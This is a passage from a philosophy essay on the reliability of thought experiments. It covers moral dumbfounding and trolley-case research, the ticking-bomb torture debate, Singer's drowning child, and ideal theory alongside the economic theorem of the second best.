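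McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, think this method of counting excludes too many people. They put its rate of wrongful exclusions at 50%, against less than 10% for McHugh's earlier criteria, under which some people still counted as dumbfounded. In their studies outside the West, participants read four stories and a series of counterarguments, and counted as dumbfounded if they chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Half of 42 Chinese students and 49% of 181 Indian participants chose it at least once. In the Indian group, more people chose it for pushing someone in front of a trolley (26%) than for the siblings (18%), so dumbfounding isn't limited to sexual taboos.

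So dumbfounding is probably real, though less common than the first interviews suggested. But choosing "I can't think of a reason" doesn't show whether a participant believed the story. Royzman's believability ratings measure this directly, so they are more informative about the use of stipulations in ethics than either side's count of dumbfounded participants.

Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect harm because they have already condemned the act. If so, their disbelief that the act was harmless didn't produce the verdict, and they might have given the same one even if they had believed it was. To find out, a researcher has to change what people believe about harm and see whether their verdicts change.

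Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, ran a similar test. They made Julie and Mark cousins so that fewer people would give the harshest rating. Some participants then read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three irrelevant ways the holiday could have gone differently, such as taking place in Switzerland. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the first group's average rating was 5.04 and the second's was 4.57. Thinking about harm seems to affect the verdict, but the difference is small, and the second group's average was already above the midpoint.

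Stanley and colleagues also noticed that the story rules out harm but not risk. We blame a drunk driver even if he gets home without hitting anyone. A reader can likewise accept everything in the story and still condemn Julie and Mark for risking their relationship as siblings. The author could rule out risk by adding that they knew beforehand that nothing would go wrong, but people can't know that sort of thing, and readers who already gave the harmless ending 20 out of 100 are unlikely to find the new version easier to believe.

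### How certain is "will die"?

Trolley cases depend on stipulations about outcomes. In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song (2017) tested whether people accept such stipulations, using two dilemmas of their own. In one, you are driving a truck and can either hit a car with five people in it or swerve into one passer-by. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless you push an innocent man, James, off a cliff. In the second of their two experiments, the text told 401 participants exactly who "will die" and who "will not die" after each choice. Participants then estimated the probability of each outcome.

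If participants had accepted the text, every answer would have been 100%. On average, they rated the stated deaths about 77% likely and the stated survivals 54% likely. Their doubts also differed between the dilemmas. The published regression implies that people gave the five about a 74% chance of surviving if the truck swerved, but only about 40% if James went over the cliff. The lower estimate is understandable, since a gangster who makes such a demand may not keep his word.

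These averages allow a rough calculation of the deaths that participants expected, counting anyone who doesn't survive as dead.

| Choice | Deaths according to the text | Deaths participants expected |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve into the passer-by | 1 | 2.1 |
| Hit the car | 5 | 4.1 |
| Push James | 1 | 3.9 |
| Refuse to push James | 5 | 4.0 |

According to the text, pushing James saves as many lives as swerving, but participants estimated that swerving saves two lives and pushing him saves almost none. Among those who had to choose between the two original options, about 73% thought it morally better to swerve, and about 41% to push. Psychologists usually explain this sort of difference by saying that people recoil from killing with their own hands, or that they respect a duty not to. But some of the difference may come from people who want to save as many lives as possible and don't trust the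 gangster.

Shou and Song tested whether people choose first and then adjust their probability estimates to justify the choice. They asked some participants for probabilities before they chose, and offered others an extra option in which nobody dies, which removed the need to defend either of the original options. The estimates hardly changed. That makes it less likely that people invented them as excuses, though it doesn't prove that the estimates caused the choices.

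Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues also found, in the seven studies (968 participants) of *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, that people replace stipulated outcomes with their own estimates of how likely those outcomes are, which affect their moral judgements. A more realistic setting doesn't necessarily help. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports that setting a hospital dilemma in the pandemic made it seem more realistic but didn't make people more willing to sacrifice one patient for five. Participants were somewhat more willing to do so if they thought the sacrifice would work, although the correlations were weak, at about 0.2.

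Part of the trouble is that "will" doesn't always convey certainty. If a shop assistant says that a battery will last an hour and a half, customers don't take this as a guarantee. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* (Shou, Olney and colleagues, 2020) compared dilemmas in which an outcome "will" happen with dilemmas in which it has a probability of 100%. People were more willing to kill one person to save five when they saw the number. An author can therefore get closer to the intended case by writing "100%".

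People don't completely disregard what they read. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which a man called Harry can stop a terrorist attack only by killing bystanders. Most participants were confident that he shouldn't kill 99 people to save 100. They split about evenly on killing one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100. They must have taken in the numbers, even if they didn't fully believe them.

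Partial belief damages the method of cases mainly when readers discount some stipulations more than others. If they discounted every stipulation equally, any difference in verdict between two cases would still come from the factor that the philosopher had changed. Shou and Song's dilemmas show how this comparison can fail. If a change from steering to pushing also makes readers less sure that the five will survive, the cases differ in two factors when the author thinks they differ in one. The switch and footbridge cases may have the same problem, because it is easier to believe that a trolley will follow its track than that one man's body will stop it.

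### One mouse or five

Experimenters can give people a choice that seems real instead of relying on their imagination. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students into a laboratory one at a time. Each saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation and said what they would do.

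In the laboratory, 16% of the students let the shock go to the five mice. Of those who had only read about the choice, 34% said they would. All the students had rated ten hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others. Those who favoured sacrifice in these dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button, but apparently not more likely to press it in the laboratory. If they did press it, they did so sooner, and they felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

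The finding that hypothetical answers didn't predict behaviour is uncertain. Bostyn et al. measured the connection with an odds ratio (1 means no connection) and got 2.14 for the imagined mice and 1.35 for the real ones. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, calculate that the laboratory study had at least a 97% chance of detecting a connection as strong as the one for imagined mice. But the published statistics put the 95% confidence interval for the real mice at roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14, so the connection may have been equally strong in both groups. Bialek (2019) rejects the view that hypothetical dilemmas tell us little about real decisions.

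The students in the laboratory also had doubts. They said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, although only 12 had been certain of it. This doubt is less harmful than doubt about the gangster, because it applies equally to both cages. If the machine has a 45% chance of working, pressing the button still cuts the expected number of shocked mice from 2.25 to 0.45.

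The mouse study wasn't the first to compare real and hypothetical choices. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point to comparisons they published in 2014 and 2015. In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people were more willing to hurt someone else for money when the choice was real than when they imagined it. People in the mouse study were also more willing to cause harm when the choice was real, but they did so to spare a larger number of mice rather than to benefit themselves. It would be hard to argue from these two studies that real choices bring out people's better or worse judgement.

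A mismatch between judgement and behaviour isn't a reason to think that the judgement is false. Someone may say, correctly, that a person who breaks a neighbour's window should own up, and then break one and walk away. Philosophers who ask what the trolley driver may do aren't trying to predict what drivers will do. They have a more serious problem when readers ignore a stipulation. If a reader thinks that pushing James would probably save nobody, "don't push him" may be the right verdict on the case she is imagining, but it isn't evidence about whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five.

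### Accept the case or argue with it?

In his 2009 essay *The Least Convenient Possible World*, the blogger Scott Alexander advised readers to accept the hypothetical and face its hardest version. One of his examples is the surgeon who could kill a healthy traveller and use the organs to save several patients. Someone had answered that this would be wrong because the patients' bodies would probably reject a stranger's organs. Alexander thought this might be medically correct, but that it let the speaker avoid saying whether the killing would be wrong if the transplants worked. He suggested imagining the world least convenient for our answer, in which the traveller is a perfect match for every patient, and seeing whether we still give it.

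This is good advice for finding out one's reasons. If a person changes her verdict once the organs match, her real objection was the risk of rejection; otherwise, she had another reason and can start looking for it. The advice also keeps readers from avoiding the question by pointing to a practical flaw, which nearly every imagined case has.

The opposite advice is to treat a reader's resistance as evidence about the case. Readers who doubted Julie and Mark's happy ending, or the gangster, were drawing on what they knew about families and gangsters. A reader who seems to be avoiding the question has sometimes found a gap in the case, as Stanley and colleagues did when they separated "no harm occurred" from "nobody took a risk". A reader who does as Alexander asks may only be going along with the premise without believing it, like the students in Royzman's second study.

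Alexander's advice also becomes less reliable the further one follows it. Each inconvenient fact we add takes the case further from people's experience, and if moral intuitions resemble intuitions about motion, we should trust them least in the most unfamiliar cases. A surgeon who knows that every transplant will succeed, that nobody will ever find out and that no future patient will be afraid of hospitals is unlike any surgeon we have met, so our horror at what he does may be a response to ordinary surgeons.

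The two pieces of advice conflict less if authors ask readers what they believe. Royzman's and Shou's questions check whether readers accept a story's assumptions, much as a physicist reads a pressure gauge to check that a chamber is empty of air before dropping a feather. Take the man who promised his dying friend to pass on some money to a nephew, but would rather give it to a hospital. A reader says he must keep his word because the nephew might find out. Following Alexander, we add that the friend told nobody and left no papers. If the reader now says the man may give the money away, the risk of discovery was her reason. If she says he still may not, and agrees that nobody could find out, she is judging the secret promise. But if she replies that secrets like this always come out in the end, she is still judging a promise that someone might discover, and repeating the stipulation more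 firmly is unlikely to change that.

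## When is an idealised case a bad guide to what to do?

A reader who accepts everything an author has stipulated and reaches the right verdict about the case may still go wrong when she acts on it. The philosopher James Wilson uses two terms from experimental science to distinguish mistakes about the case from mistakes in applying the verdict elsewhere. A drug trial has internal validity if the drug caused the improvement that researchers saw in their patients, and external validity if the drug will also help patients outside the trial, who may be older or take other medicines. On Wilson's account, a thought experiment in ethics is internally valid if the verdict is right about the imagined case, and externally valid if the verdict also holds in the real situations the author wants to learn about.

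Readers who quietly doubt a stipulation are judging a different case, which threatens internal validity. External validity can fail even when readers accept every stipulation. Brun notes that Jonathan Dancy thinks the step from imagined cases to real ones is inherently problematic. This fits Dancy's view that one factor can count for an act in one setting and against it in another. But real cases also differ from one another, and we sometimes learn from them. It seems better to look at what happened when people tried to use particular verdicts. Politicians have used one to defend torture, and Peter Singer has used another to argue that people in rich countries should give away much of their money.

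### The ticking bomb

A terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city. The police have caught him, and only torture will make him reveal where the bomb is before it kills thousands of people. Most people who consider this case think it is permissible for the police to torture him.

McMahan's *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* cites an early version of the ticking-bomb case from a 1973 article by Michael Walzer. In Walzer's version, a political leader authorises the torture of a rebel who "knows or probably knows" where several bombs are, and the leader believes that doing so is abominable. Later writers replaced the several bombs with a nuclear bomb and dropped the "probably". McMahan thinks these changes made the example less realistic but more useful for moral reflection.

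The example matters outside philosophy because the UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions. Mayerfeld traces the wording of the ban to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, and reports that people who want an exception for terrorism always cite the ticking bomb. According to the Prindle Institute (2022), British politicians including the former prime ministers Boris Johnson and Theresa May used the example in evidence to a parliamentary committee when defending the possibility of authorising torture.

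An official who wants to act on the verdict needs at least six things to be true. The table gives each an illustrative 80% chance of being true if the ones above it are true.

| Condition | Chance that it and all those above it hold |
|---|---|
| There is a bomb | 80% |
| The captive is the person who planted it | 64% |
| He knows where it is now | 51% |
| He will tell the truth under torture | 41% |
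| There will be time to act on what he says | 33% |
| Nothing else would have worked | 26% |

Even if each condition were 95% likely, all six would hold only 74% of the time. For all six to hold 90% of the time, each would have to be more than 98% likely.

A low total doesn't by itself make torture wrong. Someone who cares only about the number of lives could reason that a 26% chance of saving a thousand people is worth 260 lives, and order the torture anyway. The third row is more troubling, because there is a 49% chance that the captive has nothing to tell, and his interrogators may not be able to distinguish a man who doesn't know from one who is holding out.

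Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, asks how far this reasoning about odds would go. A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives means ten lives saved on average, so may officials torture nine people for it? If one of fifty prisoners knows where a terrorist leader is hiding, may they torture all fifty? And if a suspect holds out, why not torture his child in front of him, who is no more innocent than the forty-nine prisoners who know nothing? A defender of torture must either require near certainty, which would hardly ever permit torture, or let officials act on the odds, which would permit them to torture many people who have done nothing.

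Luban discusses a real case that people cite in favour of torture. In 1995 the Philippine police tortured a bomb-maker for weeks, breaking most of his ribs, and obtained information that stopped a plot to blow up eleven airliners. They came so close to killing him that they were surprised he survived. But when they started, they had heard only of possible threats against the Pope and didn't know about the airliner plot, so they couldn't have used it to justify their decision to torture him.

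### Where does the torturer come from?

The table still treats torture as a single decision made on one day. *Torture in Dreamland* (Shue 2006) argues that this is also a mistake. In 1978 Shue had used a ticking-bomb case to show that torture could be permissible in exceptional circumstances. His later article is about what a government would need to act on that conclusion.

Getting the truth out of an unwilling man within hours takes skill, which interrogators can acquire only through training and practice. A government that wants to be ready for one real bomb must therefore employ torturers, people to train them, and officials to run the organisation between emergencies. In the imagined case, a competent torturer is there when the police need him, and nobody has to decide what to do with him afterwards. Shue concludes that no real government can limit itself to the rare and reluctant torture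 of the example, and that it can only have torture as an institution or do without it.

Luban makes a similar argument in more detail. He asks whether universities would teach torture, whether researchers would get grants to improve it, and whether doctors would specialise in keeping captives alive until they talked. He also points out that in a real organisation, somebody further up the chain of command decides whether there is a ticking bomb, and the interrogator carries out the order.

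Luban cites historical evidence that torture spreads. By his account, Israel's Supreme Court retreated in 1999 from its earlier acceptance of milder forms of torture because interrogators were using them on two-thirds of their Palestinian captives. In Argentina in the 1970s, members of armed groups fled once a comrade had been missing for 48 hours, so the military had two days to get information out of a captive. Many of the torturers had qualms at first, but by the end young officers were betting on who could kidnap the prettiest girl to rape and torture.

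An opponent of torture chose these examples, and we can't tell from them how often a government that allowed torture only in emergencies would go further. But the Argentine case is hard to dismiss, because it started with a real deadline and reluctant torturers, much like the imagined case. *Heaven*, an essay on whether anything can be absolutely wrong, lists the certainties that real cases lack, and it gives the most importance to the certainty that institutions would confine torture to the rare case. It also reports the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's argument that a law permitting torture would corrupt law itself.

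Shue describes idealisation as adding good features to an example and abstraction as deleting bad ones, and credits the distinction to O'Neill. Hope (2016) objects that this misreads O'Neill, who was separating false statements from omissions. Hope also argues that Shue's version makes no sense, since imagining a world without slavery could be either adding freedom or deleting domination. Hope is right, but Shue's argument doesn't depend on how he draws the distinction. In O'Neill's terms, assuming certainty about the captive's guilt is an idealisation, because it is false of real interrogations, and saying nothing about training is an abstraction. Assuming that officials will torture once and never again is another idealisation.

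### A counterexample is not a policy

McMahan replies that the critics have misunderstood the example's purpose, which is to refute the claim that torture is always morally wrong. One permissible instance, however rare, is enough to do that. He thinks the example is, if anything, more realistic than most that philosophers use, including the trolley problem.

McMahan finds a different fault in the ticking-bomb case from those Shue and Luban describe. He thinks the thousands of potential victims lead readers to believe that torture is permissible because of the numbers. He imagines a case where the captured terrorist has ordered his followers to torture one innocent person at an unknown place, and only torturing the terrorist will reveal where. McMahan thinks this could be permissible even if the terrorist would suffer more than the victim, because the terrorist is responsible for the fact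 that somebody must suffer. On this view, the police may torture the bomber mainly because he has made himself liable to it, and they would need a much stronger justification to torture anyone else.

This answers Luban's questions about the forty-nine prisoners and the child, who aren't responsible for any bomb. But it makes the second row of the table crucial, because there is a 36% chance that the captive didn't plant a bomb. McMahan replies that uncertainty affects every kind of defensive harm. A police officer who shoots a gunman could be wrong about him too, but we don't conclude that she must never shoot. He grants that the risk is generally much greater with torture, but calls this a difference of degree. The difference may be very large, since an officer can usually see the gun and the person it is aimed at, whereas an interrogator has to infer that there is a bomb and that the captive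 planted it.

McMahan nevertheless wants the law to forbid all involuntary torture. Throughout history, he says, people have used torture almost exclusively against the innocent and for unjust ends, and deterring this is more important than protecting the rare torturer who acts rightly. Suppose, for illustration, that one interrogation in a thousand involves a real ticking bomb, and that officers classify 95% of cases correctly. In a thousand interrogations, they will probably recognise the real case but also mistake about 50 others for it. If the law let officers torture whenever they believed they had found a ticking bomb, they would torture about 50 people wrongly for each one they tortured rightly.

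McMahan and his opponents therefore agree about policy. In Wilson's terms, McMahan defends the internal validity of the example and denies that the verdict carries over to law. He is right that an absolutist has to say why the police may kill a gunman but never torture a bomber. But this defence doesn't help the politicians, because they used the example to support the possibility of authorising torture. Someone might offer the ticking bomb as a reason for a policy and then, when critics ask about training and false alarms, say that it was only a counterexample. That is the retreat Musgrave described, from a claim about real cases to one about imagined cases.

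Some critics think that even the modest use does harm. Luban compares it to persuading a vegetarian to eat one oyster. Once an opponent of torture admits a single exception, she seems to have no principle left and can only bargain over when torture is allowed. Scheppele, in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, describes the same shift, after which people argue only about how bad the consequences have to be. McMahan thinks denying the exception is a worse tactic, because most people find the example convincing and will think its opponents naïve. He would grant the exception and then explain why it is largely irrelevant to law. Which tactic works better depends on how audiences respond, and neither side settles that by analysing the example. But someone can admit the exception without accepting that only bargaining remains, as McMahan does.

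### The child in the pond

Critics make some of the same complaints about Singer's drowning child case, although here the recommended act is giving money. In the case, you are on your way to work when you see a small child drowning in a shallow pond. You can easily pull him out, but you will ruin your new shoes. Singer thinks you obviously must save him, and he first used a version of the case in 1972 to argue for famine relief.

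Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, sets out Singer's argument like this:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medical care.
2. If you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything nearly as important, it is wrong not to.
3. By donating to aid agencies, you can prevent such suffering and death without sacrificing anything nearly as important.
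4. So if you don't donate, you are doing something wrong.

The pond supports the second step. Singer takes that principle to be the best explanation of why you must save the child, so a reader who agrees about the child has apparently already accepted the principle. Brun notes that in 1972 Singer offered the pond only as an illustration of a principle he defended independently. If it is only an illustration, the differences between ponds and famines don't matter as long as the principle is true, but readers need some other reason to believe it.

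Few people doubt the verdict on the pond itself, but the economist Bryan Caplan does. He suggests that we would praise the rescuer as a hero for doing more than he must. In an exchange on Econlib, he adds that Anglo-American law has long denied that people have an enforceable duty to help strangers. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski finds Caplan's doubt implausible, and thinks that anyone who walked past without a very good excuse would be acting quite wrongly. Most of the argument has been about whether the verdict carries over to donations, which we can examine by putting back the details that the pond case leaves out.

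### Will the money save anyone?

Someone who pulls a child out of a pond can see that they have done so, but a donor may never know whether their money saved anyone. In his 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, Singer asks readers to suppose that $200 saves a child's life. Suppose instead that $200 has only a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. In the equivalent pond case, you see something splashing and know there is a one-in-twenty chance that it is a child and not a dog. Many people would probably still say you should ruin your shoes to find out. Singer's conclusion would still hold, because a 5% chance of saving a child matters far more than $200, though each life saved would now cost $4,000 on average.

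The third step would fail if donations did no good, or did harm. Timmerman lists David Fagelson, Paul Gomberg and David Schmidtz among the philosophers who reject it. The philosopher Leif Wenar argued in *Poverty Is No Pond* (2011) that donors are much less able than the passer-by to know what their actions will do. If aid sometimes harms people, donors face a risk of doing harm as well as a small chance of success, and multiplying $200 by twenty doesn't account for that risk.

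Much of this uncertainty comes from intermediaries. The passer-by rescues the child himself, whereas a donor pays an agency, which hires staff, deals with local officials and decides where to work. It may hire nurses who would otherwise have worked in public clinics, or relieve a government of the need to provide a service. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), Peter Unger went through a long list of differences between pond rescues and donations, and argued that such differences don't weaken the duty to give.

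Unger and Wenar may both be partly right. It is hard to see why a child's death should matter less because a nurse would have prevented it with your money. But an agency can have side effects that a passer-by doesn't, and these affect whether the third step is true. Researchers can investigate this, for instance by comparing deaths in villages that did and didn't receive mosquito nets, although such a trial may miss effects on governments or effects that appear years later.

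A mistake also does less harm here than in the torture case. If a donation achieves nothing, the donor has lost $200, whereas officials who misjudge a captive have tortured someone for nothing. A donor can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence that the imagined case resembles the real one, unless the donation carries a serious risk of harming somebody.

### Other people on the bank

The passer-by is alone, but millions of people could give to an aid agency. Singer thinks it absurd to say you would be less obliged to save the child if you saw other people standing equally close and doing nothing. Timmerman grants this, but notes that on Michael McKinsey's view, the number of people who could help can lessen an obligation, depending on how the others act.

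In 1972 Singer considered a more careful objection. If everyone in his position gave £5 to relieve the refugees from East Bengal, there would be enough, so perhaps nobody had to give more than £5. He answered that not everyone was giving £5. The objector had worked out the amount by assuming that everyone would give, then applied it to a situation in which some people weren't giving.

Liam Murphy defends something closer to the objector's view in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He argues that other people's failure to do their share shouldn't increase what morality demands of us. On that view, donors still have to give but may stop at their fair share, which weakens Singer's conclusion. Hope disagrees, and can't understand how a just and kind person could think it unfair to do more when others do too little.

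Suppose instead that six children are drowning in the pond and three adults are on the bank, so that a fair share is two children each. If two of the adults walk away, Murphy's principle seems to allow the third to go home after saving two, with four still in the water. This is hard to accept, which favours Singer and Hope. But the case differs from donating, because the third adult will be finished in a few minutes, while a donor who gives everyone else's share as well may never be finished.

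### Hundreds of ponds, every day

Timmerman thinks readers assume, without noticing, that emergencies like the pond are rare. They picture someone who hasn't ruined his clothes to save a drowning child before and won't have to again. But there is always another child whom a donation could save, so Singer himself concludes that after giving $200, you must keep giving until a further gift would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a child's life.

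Timmerman restores this feature by imagining a woman, Lisa, whose bank account hackers are draining by $200 every five minutes until she gets to the bank. On her way she passes hundreds of shallow ponds, each with a drowning child who would take about five minutes to save. An hour of rescuing therefore saves twelve children and costs her $2,400. When she enters the bank, the children still in the ponds will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

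According to Singer's principle, Lisa must keep pulling children out until she has little left beyond the necessities of a healthy life, and start again whenever she earns more. Timmerman thinks she may, at least once in her remaining eighty years, stop early enough to afford an evening at the theatre. If he is right, the principle is false, because an evening at the theatre isn't nearly as important as a child's life. He still thinks Lisa must save a great many children, so he accepts a duty to give while rejecting Singer's argument for giving so much.

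Timmerman has changed very little else. He stipulates that Lisa is alone and that each rescue saves a child who would otherwise have died, so wasteful agencies and idle bystanders can't be a reader's reasons for letting her go to the theatre. He expects two replies. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by how much good they do for everyone, will say that Lisa must never stop. Timmerman answers that Singer meant to persuade people who don't already accept consequentialism. Singer might also say that our intuitions about Lisa are unreliable, but then he can't rely on our intuitions about the single pond. As Timmerman acknowledges in a footnote, Singer does trust some intuitions about abstract principles, so he could defend the second step without any pond case. Logins (2016) raised objections to Timmerman in *Save the children!*, and Timmerman has answered them.

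The disagreement about Lisa depends partly on what we compare with a child's life. Each $200 matters less than a child's life, so if she considers the losses one at a time, she can never justify stopping. If she adds them up, she loses nearly everything she enjoys, which may well matter as much as one life. The philosopher Garrett Cullity calls these the iterative and aggregative approaches. Choosing between them is like choosing whether to check omitted factors one by one or to check what Mäki calls their joint negligibility. But a consequentialist will add up the rescues too and compare Lisa's total loss with thousands of children's lives, and on that comparison she still has to go on.

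Timmerman suggests that we owe aid agencies whatever we would have to sacrifice in Lisa's position, though he isn't sure how much that is. Her case has more external validity than the single pond because, as in a donor's life, the demands don't stop. But the unending demands also make it much stranger, so we have less reason to trust our verdict on it. Most of us can imagine ruining a pair of shoes to save a child, but nobody has walked past hundreds of drowning children every morning for years, and readers may excuse Lisa's evening at the theatre partly because they can't imagine anyone living like that.

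## Does coming closer to an ideal society make things better?

Singer's pond idealises a single choice, whereas Rawls idealised a whole society. He thought reformers should first work out what a perfectly just society would be like. This suggests a strategy of comparing our society with the ideal and removing the differences one by one. In 1956 two economists proved that this kind of strategy can fail even in an ordinary market.

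### An aim and a standard

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls admitted that the pressing problems are about injustice, which his ideal theory leaves out. But he thought the ideal had to come first because it provides "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". The ideal gives reformers a just society to move towards as far as they can. It also lets them judge existing institutions by how far these depart from it without good reason.

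The claim that an ideal is a standard for judging a society is separate from the claim that the society should aim for it. A runner may compare her times with the world record without trying to break it, and a society might use an ideal in the same way.

### Do we need to know the best to recognise the better?

Amartya Sen argued in 2006, and at greater length in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), that we don't need the ideal as a standard for comparing societies. We can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mont Blanc by measuring both, without knowing which mountain is the highest in the world. Similarly, we can know that abolishing slavery makes a society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society is like. Sen also thought that a description of the perfect society wouldn't be enough to rank imperfect ones. Someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white wine to a mixture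 of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

Rawls could accept most of this, because he tested his theory against judgements such as "slavery is unjust". The dispute is about harder comparisons, where people's judgements conflict and they want a principle. Some comparisons depend on an ideal. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, gives the example of a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest. The judges rank contestants by how closely they resemble Chaplin, and a judge who had never seen him couldn't rank them.

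Barrett doubts that justice works like the contest. Suppose a perfectly just society has no oppression, and one society is more just than another if it comes closer to having none. To apply this standard, we need a way to tell which of two societies has more oppression. But then we can compare the two directly, and mentioning the perfectly just society adds nothing.

The objection wouldn't work if justice required a moderate amount of something, as soup requires a moderate amount of salt. We would then have to know the right amount before we could say which of two societies was closer to it. Barrett has never come across a plausible principle of this kind. Punishment can be too lenient or too harsh, so to judge a sentence we need an idea of what the crime deserves. But even here, a perfectly just society can't supply that idea if nobody there commits crimes.

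Rawls also used the ideal to judge how people may resist injustice. He thought that protesters in a nearly just society may break the law only peacefully, but that people in a deeply unjust one may go further. It seems to follow that we must know the ideal to know how near we are to it. Barrett tests this by changing the ideal while keeping the facts the same. A woman might once have thought that people's prospects may justly depend on their talents and choices, and now think they should depend only on choices. Her society is now further from her ideal, but she has no new reason to think violence permissible. She might have one if she discovered slavery in her society. How people may resist seems to depend on the injustice they face, rather than on how far their society is from the ideal.

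### Climbing the wrong mountain

John Simmons defended Rawls in 2010 using Sen's own mountain analogy. Climbing the nearest slope takes us higher, but it may lead to a lesser peak, and we would then have to come down again to reach the highest one. A society could likewise make a series of real improvements and end up where every small change would make it worse, although a far more just society is possible. Sen may be right that we can compare two options without knowing the best, but we can't learn from that comparison where each option leads.

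Barrett describes two ways this can happen. Two reforms may each do good alone but do harm together. Some people fear that this is true of generous welfare payments and open borders, because the welfare system couldn't pay for everyone who came. Or two reforms may work well together, but making one first may prevent the other. If opening the borders weakened public support for welfare payments, a country that wanted both would have to start with the payments. Whether either fear is justified depends on facts about migration and voters, but a reformer who considers one change at a time won't look for those facts.

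David Schmidtz thinks the landscape of justice has pits, such as slavery, but no peak. People who climb out of a pit have achieved something definite, whether or not they are on the way to anywhere else. If he is right, nobody can miss the highest peak by climbing a lower one. But part of Simmons's worry remains, because the easiest way out of one pit may lead into another, so a reformer still needs to look beyond the next step.

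### The theorem of the second best

Under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets produce a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Real markets don't satisfy those conditions, and Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that it may be a mistake for governments to make markets satisfy as many of them as possible. According to their theorem of the second best, if one condition for the optimum can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer best.

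Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, uses fruit prices to illustrate the problem. Apples sell for $3 a pound and bananas for $1, which is what an extra pound of each costs to produce. A monopolist charges $3 for a coconut that costs $1.50 to produce. Shoppers therefore treat a coconut as worth a pound of apples. But the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound, so people would be better off with more coconuts and fewer apples.

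If the government can't break the coconut monopoly, it may be able to improve things with a tax that distorts the price of apples. Suppose shoppers regard apples and coconuts as close substitutes. A small tax on apples would send some shoppers back to coconuts, and this may do more good than the tax does harm by making apples too expensive compared with bananas.

The proof covers any problem of this form. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the quantity to maximise, such as welfare, where each *x* is the amount of one good. Let G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describe the combinations of goods that the economy can produce. At the best combination,

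Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every good *i*,

where Fᵢ is the rate at which welfare rises with more of good *i*, and Gᵢ is the rate at which more of it uses up what the economy can produce. The left side is the rate at which people are willing to exchange good *i* for good *n*, and the right side is the rate at which producers can switch from one to the other. If the two rates differ, as they do for coconuts, producers can make people better off by switching.

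Now suppose that something prevents the two rates from matching for the first good, so that F₁/Fₙ = k(G₁/Gₙ), where *k* isn't 1. We have to maximise F again with this as an extra constraint, and the conditions for the other goods become

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (Gᵢ + mHᵢ)/(Gₙ + mHₙ).

Here Hᵢ measures how more of good *i* would affect the blocked condition, and *m* reflects how much that condition holds welfare back. The original conditions hold only if the extra terms cancel. Economists have found cases in which they do, roughly when the other goods don't affect the blocked pair, but this would be surprising in an economy with thousands of products. Lipsey and Lancaster wrote in their summary that the second-best outcome requires departing from all the other conditions, but they proved only that we can't assume the other conditions still hold.

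### Two reforms that each make things worse

The same thing can happen with a single product. Suppose a monopolist's factory pollutes a river. If it sells *Q* units, the price is 100 − *Q*. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 40 in harm to people downstream, so its full cost is 60. A unit is worth making only if some buyer would pay at least 60 for it, so the best quantity is 40.

The net benefit is what the units are worth to their buyers minus their full cost, or 40Q − Q²/2. It is greatest at 40 units, where it equals 800. The monopolist ignores the river and maximises profit, (80 − Q)Q, which is also greatest at 40 units. Here, monopolists' tendency to sell too little exactly offsets polluters' tendency to sell too much.

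In an ideal market, firms would compete and pay for the harm they cause. The table shows what happens if the government introduces competition, a pollution tax of 40 per unit, or both.

| | No pollution tax | Pollution tax of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 40 units, net benefit 800 | 20 units, net benefit 600 |
| Competition | 80 units, net benefit 0 | 40 units, net benefit 800 |

Competition alone lowers the price to 20 and doubles sales, but the additional pollution reduces the net benefit to zero. The tax alone makes the monopolist halve production, so buyers go without units that they value at more than the full cost. Each reform corrects a real fault and brings the market closer to the ideal, but only the two together avoid a loss. Imposing half the tax on the monopolist, 20, also causes a loss, because output is then 30 units and the net benefit is 750.

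The tax lowers the net benefit by 200 under monopoly and raises it by 800 under competition, so it has no fixed value. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, describes the original result as showing that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on the context. Kagan made the same point about moral factors when he denied that killing must add the same amount of badness in every case.

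The best policy changes with the figures. If each unit did 60 of harm, the untaxed monopolist would still sell 40 units, but the net benefit would be 0. A tax equal to the harm would raise the net benefit to 150, so moving towards the ideal would help, but a tax of only 40 would raise it to 200. If each unit did only 20 of harm, the best policy would be to pay the polluter a subsidy of 40 per unit. The theorem therefore implies only that partial reform can do harm, and somebody has to work out whether it will.

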